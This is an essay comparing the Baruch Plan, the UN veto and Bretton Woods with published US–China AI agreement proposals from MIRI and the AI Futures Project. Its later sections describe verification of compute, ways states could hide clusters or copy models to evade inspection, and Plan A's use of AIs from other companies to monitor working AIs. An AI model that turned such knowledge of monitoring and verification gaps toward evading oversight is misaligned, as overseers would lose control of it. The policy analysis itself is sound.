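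There is strong evidence of bad faith on both sides. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and historians think he put forward the Gromyko proposal mainly as propaganda. Truman had lost interest in a deal by mid-1946, and Baruch was at best weakly committed to one. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. If Gromyko was right, part of the bad faith came from the commitment problem, since each leader expected the other to refuse. This is hard to confirm from the records, because a leader who wants a bomb regardless will act much like one who wants it because he expects to be cheated.

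Soviet secrecy was a separate obstacle. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors, and openness could have weakened his hold on the country as well as its defences. Skobel'tsyn expected any controlling organisation to be American in reality. Stalin's approval of inspection in November 1946 counts slightly against this explanation, but he agreed only to a general formula.

Baruch's drafting seems the least important cause. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, writes that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once. His clause on the veto gave them an easy reason to refuse. But the Acheson–Lilienthal report had also proposed beginning with raw materials, and had assured American readers that the United States would stay in a favourable position if the plan collapsed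 halfway. A better draft was possible, since in December 1945 the State Department had prepared a plan that would have let later stages begin before earlier ones were finished. It is much less clear that Stalin would have accepted it. Oppenheimer, who dismissed Baruch's plan as a negotiating position, still thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why it failed.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to make the plan fail. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have saved it. Success would have required a very different situation, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and successors willing to accept second place, or two superpowers of equal strength. They add that this is a single case, with much less evidence from the Soviet side than from the American side.

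They also draw some more encouraging lessons. A shocking new technology can turn a radical idea into official policy within months. Hard-headed nationalists may support international control, and their support may be essential, although they are likely to withdraw it early. Officials close to retirement can be useful allies because they have less to lose. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, for example, made his strongest appeal for an agreement with Moscow just before he left office.

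### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

The consultants thought control was possible because atomic energy depended on one scarce material. They wrote that the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Advanced AI chips are a little like uranium, because few factories make them. Trained models are more like clay, because a thief can copy one without removing the original, and a government that hands one over can keep a copy. Gromyko's three-month deadline would mean little for AI, because inspectors could watch a government delete its models without knowing whether it had others.

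By the 1950s, uranium had turned out to be more abundant than the consultants believed, as Summerscales notes, and this made control of the mines unworkable. Chips could likewise lose their value as a control point if more countries learn to make them or developers learn to manage with fewer.

Treating every national plant as a violation is also harder with AI. In 1946 almost nobody used atomic energy for anything but weapons, so an international monopoly would have disturbed few people. Businesses worldwide now rely on data centres, and the same building can serve ordinary customers and train a forbidden model.

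The rivals in AI are months apart today, whereas in 1946 one side had bombs and the other had none. This should make a deal easier in one respect, since two states with similar systems can give up similar things at the same time. But there would be far less warning of a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance that breaks the agreement. Baruch thought a cheating state would need up to a year to turn a seized plant into a bomb, while a state that had secretly kept a powerful model could use it at once. The consultants also expected the transition to take years, and the lead in AI could change hands in that time.

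Parity in AI may also be less stable than nuclear parity. Once two nuclear powers can each retaliate after an attack, further bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. Negotiators in 1946 had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, and AI has caused nothing comparable. Some of the other differences they listed in 2021 have since narrowed. They described AI research as relatively open and relations between the great powers as less hostile than in 1946, but leading companies now publish less about their methods and the United States restricts China's access to chips.

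Finally, governments owned the nuclear programmes. Truman could offer to transfer the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford because they belonged to the state. A president making the same offer today would be giving away the property of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and would probably need new laws and a lot of money. Private business had little at stake in 1946, but Baruch still reduced the Authority's role in mining and refining to leave more to companies. A government today may also have to ask companies what their unreleased models can do, and its negotiators cannot disclose to a rival state what the companies have not told them.

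## What did the strongest states obtain in 1944 and 1945?

The Baruch Plan failed, but governments had concluded two other ambitious settlements shortly before it. In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. In June 1945, delegates from 50 countries finished writing the Charter of the United Nations in San Francisco. In both settlements, the strongest states secured privileges that the others have never been able to take away. Five countries can veto decisions of the UN Security Council, and the United States has enough votes at the IMF to block any major change.

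### The veto, from Dumbarton Oaks to San Francisco

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials drafted most of the UN's design between August and October 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. They planned a General Assembly of all members and a Security Council of eleven, whose decisions all UN members would have to carry out. The four governments and, in due course, France would have permanent seats, and the Assembly would elect the other six members for two-year terms. The officials could not agree on how the Council should vote, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled this at Yalta in February 1945. Other countries received their invitations only in March, according to *The Participation of the Australian Government in International Debate on the Composition* (Scott, 2007). They soon found that the great powers regarded the draft as a firm commitment.

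Under the Yalta formula, any seven of the Security Council's eleven members could decide a question of procedure. Every other decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so any one of the five could block it. A country involved in a dispute had to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but it could still vote on sanctions or force. The UN therefore could not use enforcement measures against a permanent member without that member's consent.

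Seventeen of the 44 countries present at the start in San Francisco proposed changes to this formula. Some wanted to abolish the veto and others only to clarify it. Their most persistent spokesman was Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister. He accepted a veto over the use of force, because the great powers would have to do most of the fighting, but he objected to letting one government stop the Council from mediating, which he described to the newspapers as "a veto on a talking match" (quoted in Dee, *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*).

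A subcommittee sent the great powers 23 questions about when the veto would apply. They replied on 7 June that they would not use it to stop the Council from discussing a subject, which was a concession by the Soviet Union. They kept the veto for nearly everything that might follow a discussion. They argued that even an attempt at peaceful settlement could start a chain of events that ended with the Council having to use force.

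By then the great powers had made it clear that the other delegations could have a UN with the veto or no UN at all. Evatt forced a vote anyway, on an amendment that would have let any seven members approve measures for peaceful settlement. On 12 June, 10 countries voted for it and 20 against, with 15 abstaining and five absent. In *Evatt to Chifley*, Evatt (1945) told his acting prime minister that the abstainers included Belgium, Canada and India, which had all declared support for Australia's general position. He called the result remarkable evidence that the conference agreed with him. He had an obvious reason to present the defeat favourably, but only 20 of the 50 delegations, including the great powers themselves, had voted for the great powers' position.

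The smaller states had good reason to believe the threat. The US Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Evatt knew that support in Congress would vanish without a veto. The Soviet Union saw the veto as its protection against an American majority on the Council. Evatt could make no comparable threat. Dee describes his strategy as voting for the Charter even if Australia's amendments failed. The great powers could see that a small country would be worse off without a UN.

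### What the smaller states got in return

Evatt did better on the General Assembly, which the Dumbarton Oaks draft would have confined to general principles. About twenty delegations wanted it to have more power, and he negotiated for them directly with Edward Stettinius, the US Secretary of State, and Andrei Gromyko. When Gromyko kept trying to narrow the Assembly's remit, Evatt offered him three versions of the clause and demanded that he accept one. With American support, Evatt succeeded. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations on it, except on a dispute that the Council is already handling. Evatt had also wanted the Assembly to be able to take over deadlocked disputes from the Council by a three-quarters vote. He didn't get that, but in 1950 the Assembly claimed a similar right for itself.

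The smaller states also won a stronger body for economic and social affairs, a pledge to work for full employment, and regular reports on conditions in colonies. The conference adopted or otherwise satisfied 26 of Australia's 38 amendments. The University of San Francisco's *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference* nevertheless judges that the smaller nations generally failed in their main aims. That judgment is consistent with these gains, since most of the successful amendments did not affect the great powers' control over force.

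Evatt still hoped that the Charter could be changed later. He thought great-power leadership suited a period of transition, since the conference was drafting the Charter while the war was still going on. He proposed that amendments need the consent of only three of the five permanent members. The Soviet Union wanted a fixed and permanent Charter. The American delegation had some sympathy for Evatt but could not imagine Congress ratifying a document that other countries could then rewrite. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members.

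As a consolation, the other states got Article 109, which provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. If no conference had met within ten years, the question of calling one would automatically go on the Assembly's agenda in 1955. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could then call it, so no great power could veto the conference, though each could still veto whatever it proposed. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold a conference at a suitable time, but it has never held one.

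The Soviet Union cast the first veto in February 1946. The United States seldom needed to, because a proposal required seven votes out of eleven and Washington could usually persuade five members to withhold theirs. Scott calls this a hidden veto. Later that year the Assembly voted 36 to six for a non-binding Australian resolution that asked the permanent members not to let the veto obstruct the Council's work. Gromyko opposed any amendment and, according to the Australian delegation, called unanimity the backbone of the UN. Baruch's attack on the veto in the summer of 1946 was therefore aimed at the part of the new order that Moscow valued most.

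### A creditor and a debtor at Bretton Woods

The main negotiators on money were John Maynard Keynes, the most famous economist of the time, for Britain, and Harry Dexter White, an official little known outside Washington, for the US Treasury. Britain had nearly run out of gold and dollars by the end of 1940 and depended on Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies. Skidelsky writes in *Inventing the World's Money* (2014) that Washington kept these supplies large enough for Britain to keep fighting but too small for it to rebuild its reserves. A New York newspaper estimated that the United States held about $22 billion of the world's $28 billion in gold.

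They disagreed mainly about which countries should have to adjust when trade is out of balance. A country that imports more than it exports has to pay the difference in gold or foreign money. When its reserves run low, it must borrow, cut imports or devalue its currency. A country with a surplus is under no such pressure and can pile up gold. Keynes thought American hoarding of gold had been the main cause of the world crisis after 1929.

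Keynes proposed a clearing union, a bank for central banks with its own unit of account, the bancor. Suppose Britain bought 100 bancor more from the United States than it sold there. Britain's account would go down by 100 and America's would go up by 100, without any American deciding to lend. Britain could overdraw its account up to a limit, its quota. Both countries would pay charges that rose if the imbalance persisted, so the United States would lose money unless it spent its surplus abroad.

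White proposed a fund to which every member would pay a subscription. A country in temporary difficulty could borrow from it within limits, while officials monitored the country's economic policies.

| | Keynes's clearing union | White's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | Automatic overdrafts up to each country's quota | Gold and currency that members have paid in |
| What a creditor risks | A large balance in bancor, which it cannot exchange for gold | Its own subscription |
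| Who has to adjust | Debtor and creditor | Mainly the debtor |
| Control over borrowers | Little, below the quota | Supervision of their policies |

Each plan suited its author's country, but Keynes also wanted to prevent another depression, and White wanted to prevent a return to trade barriers. Britain could also have expected more influence under Keynes's plan. According to the same newspaper, a proposal to base votes on pre-war trade would have given Britain about 50 per cent more votes than the United States. The newspaper compared this to a children's ball game in which the owner of the ball is not allowed to be captain.

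The Americans saw no need to insure themselves against becoming debtors. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 7* (McAllister, Craig and colleagues, 2014), the political scientist Darel Paul remarks that they could not imagine their country ever being in debt. The United States later became the world's largest debtor.

White's plan prevailed on nearly every major point. The fund had about a third of the resources that Keynes had wanted, and the United States kept control of most of its gold. Britain obtained a clause that would let countries limit imports from a persistent creditor, and a longer transition before it had to make sterling convertible. It lost the longer transition in the next negotiation because its outside option was no better than before. It needed an American loan after the war, and the terms agreed in December 1945 for $3.75 billion required convertibility within a year of ratification.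 Britain complied in 1947, which caused a financial crisis.

James Boughton, a former historian of the IMF, argued in a profile of White for the IMF (1998) that White prevailed over Keynes because of American economic and political power, not because of a superior intellect. *Why White, Not Keynes?* (2016) also gives some weight to White's ideas, which were more multilateral than Keynes's. The choice of forum followed from White's multilateralism. Keynes would have preferred to reach a British–American deal first, but White held a series of preparatory meetings with other countries, according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024). This must have helped the United States, since most of the countries he consulted also needed dollars.

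American negotiators also used Congress to their advantage. Paul writes that whenever the British pressed for more, the Americans replied that conservatives in Congress would never accept it. Congress then passed the agreements easily. The Americans seem to have been bluffing, though it is hard to be sure because Congress never voted on the more generous terms.

Britain was in a stronger position than its own creditors. It owed India about £1.5 billion for wartime supplies, and India could spend the money only in countries that used sterling. India and Egypt asked the conference to make the fund responsible for helping to convert such debts. Britain, the United States and France blocked the proposal and told the two countries to negotiate with London separately.

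### How the dollar got into the text

The agreement also gave the dollar a status that no other national currency had. Each member had to fix the value of its currency either "in terms of gold as a common denominator" or in terms of the US dollar. Once the dollar counted as equivalent to gold, other countries had a reason to hold dollars as reserves, and the United States could pay for imports in money it printed itself.

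The economist Benn Steil thinks White added this by stealth. His account is in *The Battle of Bretton Woods*, and the Brunswick Group's *Winning the argument losing the deal* reprints the passage. The working draft that Britain had accepted mentioned only gold. On 6 July the Americans proposed adding "a gold-convertible currency unit", and White's deputy, Edward Bernstein, called the change insignificant. Keynes had insisted before the conference that this phrase had no fixed meaning, but he was busy chairing the talks on the World Bank and never saw the change.

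On 13 July an Indian delegate asked the Americans what "gold convertible exchange" meant. Dennis Robertson, the British delegate in the room, apparently took this for a bookkeeping question and suggested that countries calculate their gold payments from their holdings of gold and US dollars. Bernstein agreed that it would be easier to treat the phrase as meaning the dollar. White, who was chairing the meeting, sent the matter to a special committee. Overnight, Steil writes, White's technicians changed "gold" to "gold and U.S. dollars" throughout the 96-page final document. White never put the changes to the meeting, and Keynes discovered them only after he had left Bretton Woods.

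White managed the conference carefully. According to Bitsen's doctoral thesis, *Engineering of Global Monetary Orders*, which uses the conference transcripts, White told the US Treasury Secretary that a chairman should keep unwelcome questions from coming to a vote. Americans were the largest group in the secretariat, and White or his staff had trained them beforehand.

But one exchange in the transcripts fits Steil's story less well. On 14 July Robertson raised the subject again in open session. He and Bernstein proposed replacing "gold convertible exchange" with "US dollars" at once, and the meeting unanimously approved the article under discussion. That article dealt with subscriptions, and the clause on currency values was in another, so White may still have made the more important change without the delegates noticing. But he did not hide the whole idea from the British delegation.

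Boughton suspects that Robertson and Bernstein had a private understanding. Bernstein told the meeting that "it has been felt" that the dollar would be easier, which sounds like a report of an earlier conversation. Lionel Robbins, another British delegate, wrote in his diary that Robertson and Bernstein were good friends and continually in session together. If Boughton is right, Robertson knew what he was agreeing to, although he may not have told Keynes.

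The wording probably mattered less than its origin suggests. The dollar was the only major currency that governments could exchange for gold in 1944, so countries would have wanted to hold it whatever the agreement said. The episode is still a useful warning for talks on AI, where a definition of "frontier model" or "compute" could look like a technical detail but determine who is bound by the agreement.

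### Quotas, votes and the American veto

Each IMF member has a quota, based mainly on the size of its economy. The quota determines how much the member pays in, how much it can borrow and how many votes it has, so every delegation at Bretton Woods wanted a large one. Raymond Mikesell, a US Treasury economist, later recalled that White had told him roughly what quotas the leading powers should have and asked him to find a formula that would produce them.

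Each member also has the same number of basic votes, which helps small countries. These votes were an American idea. Britain had proposed votes strictly in proportion to quotas, but withdrew the plan when it saw little support. Bitsen suggests that the United States could be generous because it would have the most votes under any system. As quotas grew, the basic votes' share of the total fell from about 11 per cent to about 2 per cent. A reform that took effect in 2011 fixed it at about 5.5 per cent.

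The Americans also made a less generous proposal, under which a country that borrowed from the fund would lose votes and the countries whose money it borrowed would gain them. Norway's delegate was "horrified by the spirit" of this division of countries into the virtuous and the sinful. New Zealand's delegate pointed out that one very large contributor, which he did not name, might increase its votes by half. The idea survived in reduced form, and the IMF still adjusts voting power on certain matters according to how much members have used its resources.

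A country's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three members, A, B and C, have 45, 35 and 20 votes. One way to measure each member's power is to count the groups that could pass a proposal with that member but not without it.

| Votes needed | Who can pass a proposal | Who can block alone | Share of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Any two members | Nobody | A third each |
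| 70 | A and B, with or without C | A and B | Half each for A and B, none for C |
| 85 | Only all three together | Everyone | A third each |

At a threshold of 51, A has no more power than C despite having more than twice as many votes, because each needs one partner. At 70, A and B can pass anything together, so C's 20 votes are never needed. At 85, A and B fall five votes short, so C has a veto and all three have equal power again. Higher thresholds also make it harder to pass a proposal, because fewer of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes are enough: four at 51, two at 70 and one at 85.

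Important decisions at the IMF require either 70 or 85 per cent of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States has 16.50 per cent in the IMF's table, so the other members cannot reach 85 per cent without it. Japan and China have the next largest shares, about 6 per cent each. The members of the European Union have about a quarter between them and could also block a decision that needs 85 per cent if they all voted the same way. The United States has a similar share in the World Bank's main lending arm, with 16.05 per cent of the votes on 1 April 2026, according to the bank's *United States*.

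Amendments to the IMF's founding agreement used to need 80 per cent of the vote. As America's share fell to around 20 per cent in the 1970s, members raised the threshold to 85 per cent, which let the United States keep its veto with a smaller share.

Researchers who calculate voting power find that the high threshold behind this veto also makes it harder for the veto's holder to pass proposals. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites work by Dennis Leech in which American power is much greater than the country's share of the votes, but falls steeply as the required majority rises. In the three-member example, A keeps its veto when the threshold rises from 70 to 85, but now has to win over C as well as B to pass a proposal. These calculations give equal weight to passing and blocking proposals, but a state that wrote the rules and is content with them will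 care much more about blocking changes.

### The price of membership, or a ranking fixed in 1945?

Defenders of these privileges see them as necessary to get powerful states to join the UN and stay in it. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Germany, Japan and Italy left it in the 1930s. All five permanent members are still in the UN. Scott adds that American, British and Soviet leaders agreed that there could be no peace if the United States and the Soviet Union were at odds. If so, the Council would have gained little by outvoting one of them.

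The Soviet Union's choices about the UN and the IMF support this view. It joined the UN, where it could veto anything important. It also signed the Bretton Woods agreement, after bargaining its IMF quota up to $1.2 billion, less than half of America's. But at the end of 1945 Stalin decided not to join the IMF. Boughton writes in The Nation's *Dirtying White* that Stalin feared American control and had some reason to. This is only one comparison, and Stalin may also have stayed out because members had to disclose economic information that he preferred to keep secret.

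The case against giving the strongest states special privileges is that the strong states of 1945 have kept theirs long after the ranking of states changed. Britain and France have permanent seats on the Security Council, while India, the most populous country, does not. The Beijing government took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet Union's in 1991, but no country has ever joined or left the group of five permanent members. The Council has grown only once, from 11 members to 15 in 1965. All four new seats were for elected members, so the great powers gave up very little.

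Japan, Germany, India and Brazil made a serious but unsuccessful bid for permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 2005. Some of the obstacles came from outside the five permanent members. Italy opposed a seat for Germany, Pakistan opposed one for India, and African countries could not agree with the four on whether new permanent members should have a veto. Even if Article 108 had not let each of the five block amendments to the UN Charter, it might have been difficult to find two-thirds of the UN's members willing to promote the same few countries.

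The IMF has adapted better, though slowly, because members can change the quotas without rewriting a list of leading states. In 2010 members agreed on a reform that gave emerging economies more weight and made China the third-largest member by quota. The United States supported the reform, which preserved its veto, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. It took effect in January 2016. The next quota increase, agreed in 2023, was proportional to existing quotas, so it left the ranking unchanged. China produces about a sixth of the world's output, and the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) contrasts its economic rise with its static voting power.

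In 2013, while Congress was delaying the IMF reform, China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The Obama administration discouraged allies from joining, but Britain applied in March 2015, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank opened in Beijing with 57 founding members, ten days before the IMF reform took effect.

China probably founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank partly out of impatience with the IMF. It also had construction companies in need of work and wanted more influence in Asia. China stayed in the older institutions, so the bank was more a way to improve its outside option than a break with them. It copied the American voting model. China has about 26 per cent of the votes in the bank, and the most important decisions need 75 per cent, so it can block them alone.

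The great powers probably would have stayed out in 1945 without some kind of veto. It is less clear that they also needed a veto over every future amendment. Evatt's proposal would have let them keep control over the use of force while making it possible to revise that control later. They refused it, and the smaller states did not test whether they would have stayed out over it. A great power that rejected the whole organisation over amendments alone would have had to justify that choice at home.

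The ranking of 1945 took decades to go out of date, but one set by an AI settlement would probably do so much sooner. Fixed votes would then soon give a rising state a reason to set up a rival body. Plan A, a published proposal, would instead weight votes by "bargaining clout". Letting votes follow current strength avoids this problem but rewards each state for adding to its strength before the next count.

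Another possibility is to let privileges expire. Article 109 was weak because the veto continued if states could not agree on a change. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had the opposite default. It was to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it, so the nuclear powers needed the other members' support. In 1995 the other members used this leverage to obtain new promises on disarmament. They then extended the treaty indefinitely and have not had the same leverage since.

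## What do the published United States–China proposals contain?

Two published proposals describe a deal between the United States and China in enough detail to compare with the bargains of the 1940s. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, released a draft agreement to stop anyone from building it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, released Plan A, a scenario in which both countries keep developing AI under a shared limit and reach superintelligence in 2040. Other writers have suggested a joint laboratory, a treaty that takes effect only when AI becomes dangerous, and mutual deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's AI.

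### MIRI's limits on training, chips and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence until researchers learn how to control it, which could take decades. People could keep using the AI they already have. The proposal rests on the view that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so one built anywhere would endanger everyone.

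The draft limits training by the amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform.

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

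The ban would begin at a training scale slightly below the mid-2025 state of the art. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had proposed a similar rule for uranium mines.

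To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) and move it to a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have anything to register. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Inspectors would rely on cameras, power readings and perhaps cables between chips that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. They would also track each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

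The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is weakest at detecting hidden clusters. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, a secret cluster of 1,000 would exceed the agreement's training limit in about 12 days. To find clusters of that size, the agreement would depend heavily on sales records and whistleblowers, and members would have to offer those whistleblowers asylum.

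Better methods could also make the limits useless, because the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. The draft would therefore forbid or supervise research on improving general-purpose models, training them across scattered chips, and designing or making better AI chips. Scientists could not publish or teach forbidden research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them essential.

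The rules on chips would hurt China more than the United States. Chinese chipmakers are behind, and the draft would ban the research they need to catch up. Even a sale of chip-making machines from one Chinese firm to another would need American consent. China could veto American sales in the same way, but American companies already have good suppliers.

### Vetoes, force and the price of leaving

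An Executive Council would run the MIRI agreement. At first, only the United States and China would sit on it, and both would have to agree to any decision. Either country could therefore stop a large training run, but it could also block an inspection of a suspicious site or a finding that someone had breached the agreement. As written, each country could block a search of its own territory, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block action against itself.

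MIRI's draft treaty compensates for this by allowing a government to use force without the Council's approval if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These "Protective Actions" include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. In 1946 Acheson and Lippmann argued that the threat of war was the only real sanction against a great power, and the draft comes close to making that threat part of a treaty. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep the promise not to retaliate after an air strike on its own territory.

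The terms are strict for countries other than the United States and China. Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to a state that refused to join. If that state pursued superintelligence anyway, it would face sanctions and then the same Protective Actions. A state that joined could keep its chips if it allowed inspections, but the United States and China could amend the agreement without its vote. The UN Charter gives ordinary members more say over amendments. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or destroy its large clusters and chip factories. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

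Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and they sketch six stages as one possible path:

1. The two leaders make a joint declaration, with a promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential lists of their most dangerous systems each year, and give notice of large training runs.
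3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to make superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it.

Washington and Beijing announced a hotline in September 2026, which belongs to the second stage, but they have not made the first stage's promise about cyberattacks.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose whatever benefits better AI would have brought, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer. A government could abuse its new powers to monitor computing and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of dictatorship. They also acknowledge that a country that left the agreement could advance quickly, because the chips would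 still exist. Destroying the chips would lengthen the warning time to perhaps a decade or more, but the world would lose the use of existing AI.

The draft concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Models have improved greatly since then, so an agreement signed now would probably also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that this would require more invasive inspection.

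### Plan A's shared and rising limit

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its central assumption is that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. This description comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text.

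*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which an American president decides in the late 2020s that he cannot slow AI down while China is racing, and proposes that the two countries regulate it jointly. Each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training then stops while they negotiate. Training resumes under a rule called "Total Research Transparency", which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms. MIRI's proposal would instead suppress much of the research that this rule would make public.

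The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records. Each would move its chips, new and old, into data centres that the other could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the rest and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can, and calculates that China would still need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The equipment for checking what the declared chips are used for does not exist yet, but might be ready in one or two years.

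From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train better models in these data centres, up to a ceiling on ability that both governments would raise at the same time and rate. Anyone in the world could use the models. In the mid-2030s, the governments would pause these increases when AI roughly matched the most brilliant humans, and companies would use huge numbers of these AIs to work on making more powerful AI trustworthy. Guards would search people leaving the buildings, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the working AIs did. Around 2040, if all had gone well, governments would give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would follow.

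The AI Futures Project's proposal lets AI development continue, partly because the group doubts that any deal to pause it would survive for decades. As evidence, Astral Codex Ten cites the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

Other countries would join later as something close to non-voting observers. They would follow the rules in return for access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI alone. That claim becomes harder to defend as the plan goes on, because by 2040 countries other than the United States and China would hold 45 per cent of the world's compute, more than either of those two.

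### The power to destroy each other's compute

Plan A pauses the most dangerous improvements in software but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, whoever broke it would have far more computing power than anyone has now. In its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, calculates that a leap to superintelligence that would take a year with the compute of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. This calculation uses the AI Futures Project's assumption that ten times more compute makes AI improve itself about five times faster.

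The scenario proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese attack, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages and bomb the data centres, though it would expect the United States to do the same in return. Chip factories and robots would have to be just as exposed, because a cheating country that kept them could soon rebuild.

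The plan resembles the agreements in which European rulers once exchanged hostages. It addresses the commitment problem by letting each side make it ruinous for the other to break its promises, so neither has to rely on trust. But Forethought doubts the threat would work. A violation might go unnoticed for several days, which could be too long. A side that cheated could also copy its models elsewhere before the attack or send troops to defend its data centres. The arrangement becomes much harder to design once a third power, such as Europe, catches up. If some European data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe on its own.

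Forethought worries most about whether anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence requires a government to hold back from attacking for fear of retaliation, but compute destruction requires it to attack first, knowing that it will lose most of its own modern economy in return. By 2040 China would have 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States 35 per cent. After mutual destruction, only chips in storage would be left, divided 80 to 8 in America's favour. By punishing America, China would go from having more than half as much compute as America to having a tenth as much. Unless Chinese leaders were sure that the cheating would lead to disaster for everyone, they might prefer to race.

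The host countries also have reasons to object. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the scenario treats them as convenient sites rather than sovereign states. He adds that valuable, undefended data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. Nuclear missiles hidden in submarines create less pressure to strike first because they would survive an attack.

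Forethought instead proposes to stop building compute and let software improve slowly. It accepts the drawback that large models that reason in readable English are probably easier to supervise than smaller, more ingenious ones. But governments could add chips later, and they would find it very hard to destroy a stock of chips a hundred times today's once their economies depended on it.

### What happens when the two governments disagree?

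Plan A describes at length how each country could monitor and destroy the other's compute, but contains very little about how the two countries would decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay responding to the scenario, calls this half a deal.

Its main evidence is the scenario's 2031 episode, in which a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning. This would let an AI learn on the job from small amounts of data, and would be worth a great deal of money. But safety checks depend on testing a model before its release, and a model that kept learning could gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. More generally, under the scenario, any practice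 that most countries, weighted by their "bargaining clout", consider unsafe would be banned worldwide.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to avoid this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the balance of power does not alone decide the outcome. A government about to make its economy vulnerable to its rival would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the bombing. There is also little reason to expect wise decisions from a body in which the strongest get their way, yet the scenario relies on it for several. The essay suggests that a dispute procedure is probably missing because any that Washington liked would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

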